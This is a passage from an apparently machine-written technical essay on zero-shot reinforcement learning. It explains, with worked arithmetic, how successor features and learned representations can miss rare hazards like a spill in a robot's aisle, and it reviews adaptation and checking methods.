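Other researchers continued to work on LTL tasks in 2026, for example in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*.

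### Learned memory in zero-shot methods

Designers can let a neural network learn what to remember instead of writing an automaton. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) does this for the forward-backward representation (FB). The resulting method, FB-M, replaces the current state in F, B and the policy with a recurrent network's summary of the last 32 observations and actions.

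They tested it on simulated walking and running bodies whose sensor readings were noisy or sometimes missing. In five of six cases, ordinary FB scored less than half as much as an agent with perfect readings. FB-M generally did much better, and on the four-legged body it came close to the score of the agent with perfect readings. The choice of network mattered a great deal, since training collapsed when both F and B used a transformer or a structured state-space model as their memory.

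Jeen and colleagues use this memory to help the agent infer its true current state, which it can't observe clearly. They assume that the reward depends only on that state. Under the kitchen rule, the cost depends on what happened earlier, so the robot may be unable to determine the cost even if it can identify its exact location.

FB-M might still be adaptable to such costs, because it infers its task vector from recorded histories labelled with rewards. A designer could include in those labels a cost for entering the kitchen after handling a contaminated sample. But if the robot handled the sample 40 steps ago, a 32-step history would not include that. B would also have to distinguish contaminated histories from clean ones, which it isn't specifically trained to do. Jeen and colleagues didn't test costs that depend on history, or any safety costs.

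## Hazards absent from the tasks on which the features were learned

The kitchen rule works only if the robot can detect a contaminated sample. Similarly, successor features can't represent a penalty for anything that φ doesn't register. Designers who write the features by hand can read the list and notice that wet floors are missing. Learned features come with no such list, and the neural network may have discarded the difference between wet and dry floors before anyone wanted to penalise wet ones.

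### How learned features lose a hazard

Features can be learned from the rewards of early tasks. A network computes φ, each task gets its own weights, and training adjusts the network and the weights until the product of φ and each task's weights matches that task's rewards.

Suppose three early tasks gave the robot 0, 1 and 2 points for each step in a stockroom aisle, with the same reward on wet tiles as on dry ones. If two features fit all the rewards exactly, and the tasks' weight vectors aren't all multiples of one another, we can solve for the features of any tile from its rewards. Two tiles with the same reward in every early task must therefore have the same features, so the network couldn't represent wetness without making the fit inexact. A network with more features than it needs might represent wetness in a spare one, but the training doesn't favour this.

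The alternative is to learn features from data without rewards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) lists several techniques for this. Autoencoders learn to reconstruct each observation from a compressed version. Contrastive methods learn to tell related observations from unrelated ones. Low-rank methods approximate the environment's dynamics with a few numbers per state, and latent-predictive methods learn features that help predict later features.

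All of these methods can discard a hazard. If a puddle covers 20 of the 10,000 pixels in a camera image, an autoencoder that leaves it out can still get 99.8% of the pixels right. Representing the puddle helps a method model movement if the puddle makes the wheels slip and the robot drove through puddles while collecting data, but representing a chemical spill that harms people without affecting the wheels does not. HILP, a method used in many recent experiments, arranges the features so that the distance between two states' features reflects how hard it is to get from one state to the other. A wet tile is one step from its dry neighbours, so its features are nearly the same as theirs.

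### One spill in a thousand tiles

Suppose the aisle has 1,000 tiles and the only relevant feature is 1 on every tile of the aisle. On a new task, 999 of the tiles have a reward of 1, and one tile with a chemical spill has a reward of −100. The least-squares weight is the mean of these rewards:

w = (999 × 1 − 100)/1,000 = 0.899.

The predicted reward for driving through the spill is therefore 0.899, the same as for any other tile. The prediction is off by 0.101 on each dry tile and by 100.899 on the spill, and the average absolute error is about 0.2.

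A larger penalty doesn't help, because no weight makes the robot steer around one tile. The weight stays positive until the penalty exceeds 999 and then turns negative for the whole aisle, so the robot can only learn to favor the aisle or avoid it.

If the spill is missing from the labelled data, the weight is exactly 1 and every error is zero, so the designers see no sign of a problem.

The same arithmetic applies to larger sets of features. If we fit d independent features to n labelled states and then lower one state's reward by H, its predicted reward falls by hH, where h is the state's leverage, a number between 0 and 1. The n leverages add up to d, so their average is d/n. In the aisle, d/n is 1/1,000, and lowering the spill's reward by 101 lowers its predicted reward by 0.101. With 100 features and 10,000 labelled states, the predicted reward of a state with average leverage falls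 by 1% of the penalty. A feature that is 1 only at the spill gives the spill a leverage of 1, so its predicted reward falls by the full penalty.

### Three faults with different remedies

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, give two reasons why zero-shot policies fall short: projecting a reward onto the features can remove crucial parts of it, and the training data may not cover the states that matter. For a hazard, it helps to separate poor coverage in the data the robot uses to fit the task weights from poor coverage in the data it uses to learn ψ.

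| Fault | Result at the spill | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Wet and dry tiles have the same features | Every choice of weights predicts the same reward for both | A new feature |
| The features differ, but the labelled data contain few or no wet tiles | The weight on wetness is unreliable or arbitrary | Labelled examples of wet tiles |
| The features and weights are right, but ψ is wrong | The robot miscounts the wet tiles ahead | Data on what happens along that route |

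The wrong remedy can make the robot useless instead of safe. If wet and dry tiles have the same features, the designers might count the spill ten times in the fit. The weight then becomes (999 − 1,000)/1,009, or about −0.001, and the robot avoids the entire aisle.

We can add a second feature that is 1 only on wet tiles. If the labelled data include the spill, least squares finds the exact weights, (1, −101). If they don't, the second feature is 0 in every example, so any weight on it fits equally well. Most software then chooses the weight smallest in magnitude, which is 0, and the predicted reward for the spill is again 1.

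The designers could have the robot explore to find the missing examples. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) reports that undirected exploration left the forward-backward representation (FB) with data from a narrow range of behaviours. The paper's method estimates how often the agent has reached each kind of state and directs it towards the rare ones. The method improved performance on simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, and the policies also worked on a real one.

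However, a robot that explores rare states will find hazards by entering them, so the designers would need a simulator or staged examples for the dangerous ones. Hu and colleagues also report that the robot explored even less when they added a term that favoured natural, stable motion, perhaps because the term gave high values to standing still.

The third fault can remain even when the features and weights are perfect. Suppose no stored policy entered the aisle, so a network trained only on dry floors predicts 0 wet tiles there. If the true discounted count is 0.9, the value is too high by 0.9 × 101, or about 91 points. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) makes such errors more dangerous because it picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it is likely to choose an overestimated one.

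Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found clear signs of errors of this type in FB. The successor measure records expected visits, so it can't be negative, but the learned versions had many negative values and others that were far too large. During training, FB estimates the outcomes of actions that its own policy prefers, even if the data contain no such actions. The paper's method, BREEZE, instead estimates the best value among actions that do occur in the data and keeps the policy close to those actions. It had the best or nearly the best results on two benchmarks.

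Staying near the data may also protect a robot from hazards that its features miss, if the people who collected the data avoided those hazards. This is an inference, since the benchmarks did not test it. Staying near the data would not protect the robot from a new spill in a familiar aisle, where the data support driving straight ahead.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem when the agent chooses its task vector. The method estimates how much more often a policy would visit each state than the data do, then uses these ratios to reweight the recorded rewards. The ratio is zero by definition wherever there are no data. This prevents the method from assigning made-up rewards to unseen states, but harm in those states also doesn't count against a policy. The method partly compensates by penalising policies whose visits differ greatly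 from the data.

### The price of adding or changing a feature

If the features can't distinguish the spill, the designers have to add one that can. Each stored policy then needs a new entry in its successor features, the expected discounted number of wet tiles, so a library of 20 policies needs 20 new functions. The old entries remain valid, because counting wet tiles doesn't change a stored policy's expected number of deliveries. The robot may be able to learn the new entries from its old logs if they contain images that show the puddles, but if they contain only the old features, it has to collect new data.

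None of this creates a policy that avoids spills. GPI can use the new entries to choose between actions, but it can only combine policies that the robot learned when spills didn't matter.

Methods that use a single network for all task vectors need further training for the same reason. Their old policies correspond to tasks in which wetness has a weight of 0, so the agent must practise on tasks that penalise wetness. Most methods draw task vectors at random from a sphere. With 100 features, fewer than one vector in a million has a weight below −0.5 on any given feature, so the agent would almost never practise a task mainly about avoiding spills.

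Bendib and colleagues identify a related weakness of random task vectors. On average over such vectors, the variance in return between policies is the sum of the variances of their individual feature totals, divided by the number of features. If that sum stays bounded as designers add features, policies become harder to tell apart. Bendib and colleagues instead make task vectors from the data by adding up the discounted features over a stretch of a recorded run and rescaling the total. This improved zero-shot performance by an average of 20%.

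This way of making task vectors could be a poor source of safety tasks. A count of wet tiles can't be negative, so none of the vectors would penalise wet tiles. Learned features can take negative values and might not have this problem, but with hand-written counts the designers would have to add the avoidance tasks themselves.

Changing the existing features takes more work than adding one. If the network that computes φ changes, the stored ψ is still the expected sum of the old features.

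If every new feature is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones, the same weighted sums turn the old ψ into the new one with little computation. But such a change adds nothing to the span of the features, so it can't help represent a hazard that the old features left out.

For any other change, the old totals aren't generally enough to calculate the new ones. Suppose the designers replace the feature speed with speed squared. One policy drives at 1 metre per second for two steps, and another stands still for one step and then drives at 2. Without discounting, the old feature totals 2 for both policies, so it can't be used to work out the new totals, which are 2 for the first policy and 4 for the second.

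Even minor retraining that changes a feature by 0.01 on every step can make the stored total wrong by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.99.

### Which features to choose in advance

Because features are hard to change later, designers would like to choose good ones at the start. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Yann Ollivier works out which d features give the highest average return when the tasks are random and their rewards need not lie in the span of the features.

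The analysis starts from a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. The agent fits a new reward by least squares, predicts the value of each action under the reference policy, and shifts towards the better actions, with a penalty that keeps it close to the reference policy. Under these conditions, the best features are the reward functions for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward. A reward that is the same everywhere is useless as a feature because no action is better than any other.

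The paper considers three kinds of random task. In the first, every state and action has its own random reward. In the second, there is a single goal. In the third, a few scattered states have rewards of random size and sign. The same features are best for all three. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, these features preserve the large-scale variation of the reward, such as which end of the building is better.

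The scattered rewards most resemble hazards, since some of them are negative. But the result concerns average return, which can be high even if the features represent most single-tile penalties imprecisely. The random rewards also depend on the training data, so a state that never occurs in that data does not affect which features are chosen. A robot that stays near its reference policy is only as safe as that policy. The theory is also approximate, though its error shrinks as the penalty for leaving the reference policy grows, and the paper gives no algorithm for learning the features.

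Another result in the paper is that designers can't tell how useful a set of features is by generating random rewards and measuring how much of each reward the features leave unexplained. For completely random rewards or random goals, d independent features leave an average squared residual of N − d, where N is both the number of state-action pairs and the average squared size of the reward. On the 104-cell grid with four actions, any 100 independent features leave an average of 316 out of 416, or 76%. This figure is the same whether or not the features are useful, so to find out which hazards the features miss, designers have to name particular hazards and test those.

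### Choosing a better task vector

A cheaper option is to leave φ and ψ alone and improve the task vector. Tu and colleagues developed a method called BLS (for "beyond least squares"), which starts from a new bound on the loss. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the fitted one, and π_r and π_r̂ the best policies for each. Then

V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_r̂) ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞.

Δr is the reward residual, r̂ − r, and ‖Δr‖ is its largest absolute value in any state. ΔM is the difference between the two policies' successor measures, and ‖ΔM‖ is the total absolute difference in visits from the starting state where that total is largest. ‖ΔM‖ can't exceed 2/(1 − γ), and at that maximum the bound matches the residual term in the older bound. If both policies visit the same states equally often, the loss is zero however poorly the reward is fitted.

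An intermediate step in the proof is more informative about rare hazards. It shows that the loss is at most the sum, over all states, of the extra visits caused by the fitted reward times the amount by which that reward is too high. If the fitted reward causes an extra 0.9 discounted visits to the spill, the spill contributes 0.9 × 100.899, or about 91. A large error in a state that neither policy visits contributes nothing. The theorem assumes that π_r̂ is the best policy for the fitted reward, so it doesn't cover errors in ψ.

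Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute. They divide the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a set N containing all the others, then adjust z to lower

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z) + λR(z).

The first term raises the lowest predicted rewards in G, and the second lowers the highest predicted rewards in N. R(z) is the average squared difference between the new predictions and the least-squares predictions, and λ (here not a penalty on harm) controls how closely the two must match.

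In the aisle with one feature, G contains the 999 dry tiles and N contains the spill. The first two terms are log 999 − z and z, which add up to log 999 for any z. Lowering the spill's predicted reward lowers the dry tiles' by the same amount, so BLS does not favor changing the sign of the weight and can't repair features that fail to distinguish the hazard.

BLS does improve ordinary performance. The table gives average success rates on nine navigation and manipulation tasks from the OGBench benchmark, first with direct readings of the agent's state and then with camera images. ICVF is another method for learning features from unlabelled data.

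| Features | Least squares | BLS | Least squares, images | BLS, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| FB | 40.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% | 35.7% | 39.8% |

Performance fell on some individual tasks. With ICVF features, the success rate for moving a single cube fell from 19.5% to 13.3%, and with FB features, the success rate in one of the ant mazes fell from 51.5% to 45.7%.

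On DMC, a set of simulated control tasks, BLS improved results on 18 of 20 tasks when averaged over four types of features. This average can hide a large loss. On one corner-reaching task, the average return rose from 181.8 to 186.0, but with TD-JEPA features the return fell from 192 to 74. On HumEnv, a benchmark with a simulated humanoid, BLS improved results on 42 of 45 tasks.

Tu and colleagues also found that more features can make least squares less reliable. In a medium-sized ant maze, they trained HILP with different numbers of features but kept the number of labelled samples fixed. Least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features and only 9.2% with 500, while BLS stayed between about 80% and 88%.

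These experiments measured success and return, not safety costs, so any benefit for rare hazards is an inference. BLS might help if the features distinguish the spill and least squares has overestimated its reward, because the second term most strongly penalises high predictions for low-reward states. But N contains every state outside the high-reward set, which on the DMC tasks means the lower 95% of the labelled samples, so a state with a reward of −100 is in the same group as one that is merely unrewarding. Once the spill's predicted reward is below that of the unrewarding states, the second term has little further effect on it. BLS could then leave the prediction at −2, which a shortcut through the spill worth 3 would still outweigh.

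### Learning the residual

Sikchi and colleagues try to recover the part of the reward that the features miss. The value of any policy splits exactly into two parts:

Q_r(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·z + Q_{r − φ·z}(s, a).

The first part is the usual prediction. The second is the expected discounted sum of the reward that the linear fit misses. Their method, ReLA, trains a small neural network, the residual critic, to estimate the second part from the true rewards the agent collects on the new task. The critic takes the state itself as input, not just φ, so it could in principle learn that one tile of the aisle gives about 101 points less reward than predicted.

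But the robot has to drive through the spill and receive the penalty to learn this. Until then, the critic's training data contains no evidence that the tile differs from its neighbours.

ReLA also changes only the task vector and leaves the pre-trained policies as they are. Those policies all learned from rewards of the form φ·z, so with one feature for the whole aisle, none was rewarded for going around a single wet tile. Even with a perfect critic, the robot might only be able to drive straight through or avoid the aisle altogether. The experiments didn't include such a case, so this is an inference from the method's design.

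Sikchi and colleagues' second method, LoLA, adjusts the task vector without a residual critic. It tests several task vectors near the current one, each for a fixed number of steps from the same starting state, and moves towards those that produced more reward. This requires resetting the agent to states it has already visited, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in a real building.

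Both methods improved returns by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes on 64 simulated tasks, so the pre-trained models contained better policies than the ones that least squares selected. LoLA improved steadily, but ReLA's performance sometimes dropped at first, most noticeably in an environment where an agent moves a point mass. An early drop does little harm in a simulation, but a robot could do its worst damage in that period.

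Another of their experiments supports the idea that the missing part of the reward matters. They searched for better task vectors using either the true reward or the fitted one, and the true reward consistently gave better results. When the agent explored new states while optimising the fitted reward, performance could even fall. They suspect the fit becomes less accurate outside the original data.

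The gains may not carry over to other benchmarks. Tu and colleagues gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes on each OGBench task and averaged the results over five types of features. ReLA succeeded 20.8% of the time and LoLA 27.7%, compared with 28.7% for least squares without any adaptation and 35.1% for BLS. Rewards on OGBench are sparse, so 20 episodes may have given ReLA and LoLA little to learn from. Sikchi and colleagues reported returns but not the harm done during adaptation, so their results don't show how many accidents a residual critic would need to learn about a rare hazard.

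### Checking the residual before the robot moves

Designers who know the true reward for a set of states can check for dangerous errors before deployment. They compute φ(s)·w − r(s) for each state and sort the results, putting the largest overestimates of reward first. In the aisle, the spill is at the top of the list with an error of 100.9, even though the average absolute error is only 0.2. The sort keeps the sign of each error because an overestimate can attract the robot to a hazard, while an underestimate usually makes it too cautious.

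The check works only if the spill is in the sample. Tu and colleagues used 10,000 recorded transitions to infer each task on OGBench and DMC. A random sample of that size will usually miss a hazard that occurs in 1 in 100,000 recorded transitions. A test set held out from the same data is likely to miss it too. The designers would need to sample about 300,000 transitions for a 95% chance of including the hazard at least once.

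Staging the hazard is often an easier way to check whether the features can distinguish it. The designers can photograph a wet tile and a dry tile, run both images through the network, and compare the features. The predicted rewards can differ by at most the length of the weight vector w times the distance between the two feature vectors. If that distance is 0.01, a difference of 101 points requires w to have a length of at least 10,100. Weights that large would probably distort the predicted rewards in the rest of the task, so the designers would know they need a new feature.

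They can also look for gaps in the labelled data without knowing any rewards. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* uses a suitable measure of uncertainty to guide an agent's exploration. For labelled states s₁, …, s_n, let

V = I + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a state with features φ is then φᵀV⁻¹φ. After 999 labelled dry tiles, a robot with separate features for "aisle" and "wet" gives another dry tile an uncertainty of 0.001 and a wet tile an uncertainty of 1.001. This correctly flags the wet tile as new. But if "aisle" is the only feature, both tiles have an uncertainty of 0.001.

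The paper, which tests its exploration method on a 9 × 9 grid, presents it as an advantage that the measure ignores whatever the features omit. If a model represents position but not speed, the agent needn't waste time exploring different speeds. But the measure also can't reveal a hazard missing from the features.

A small residual doesn't show that ψ is right, because the residual measures error in the reward for one step, while ψ predicts discounted feature totals over many steps. The designers can compare ψ with the totals in logs of the same policy and check it for impossible values, such as negative visit counts. Both tests can expose errors, but neither covers routes missing from the logs.

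All the checks that use rewards also depend on what the people who label the rewards know. If they don't know that the liquid on the floor is toxic, they will give the tile a reward of 1, and the residual will be zero.
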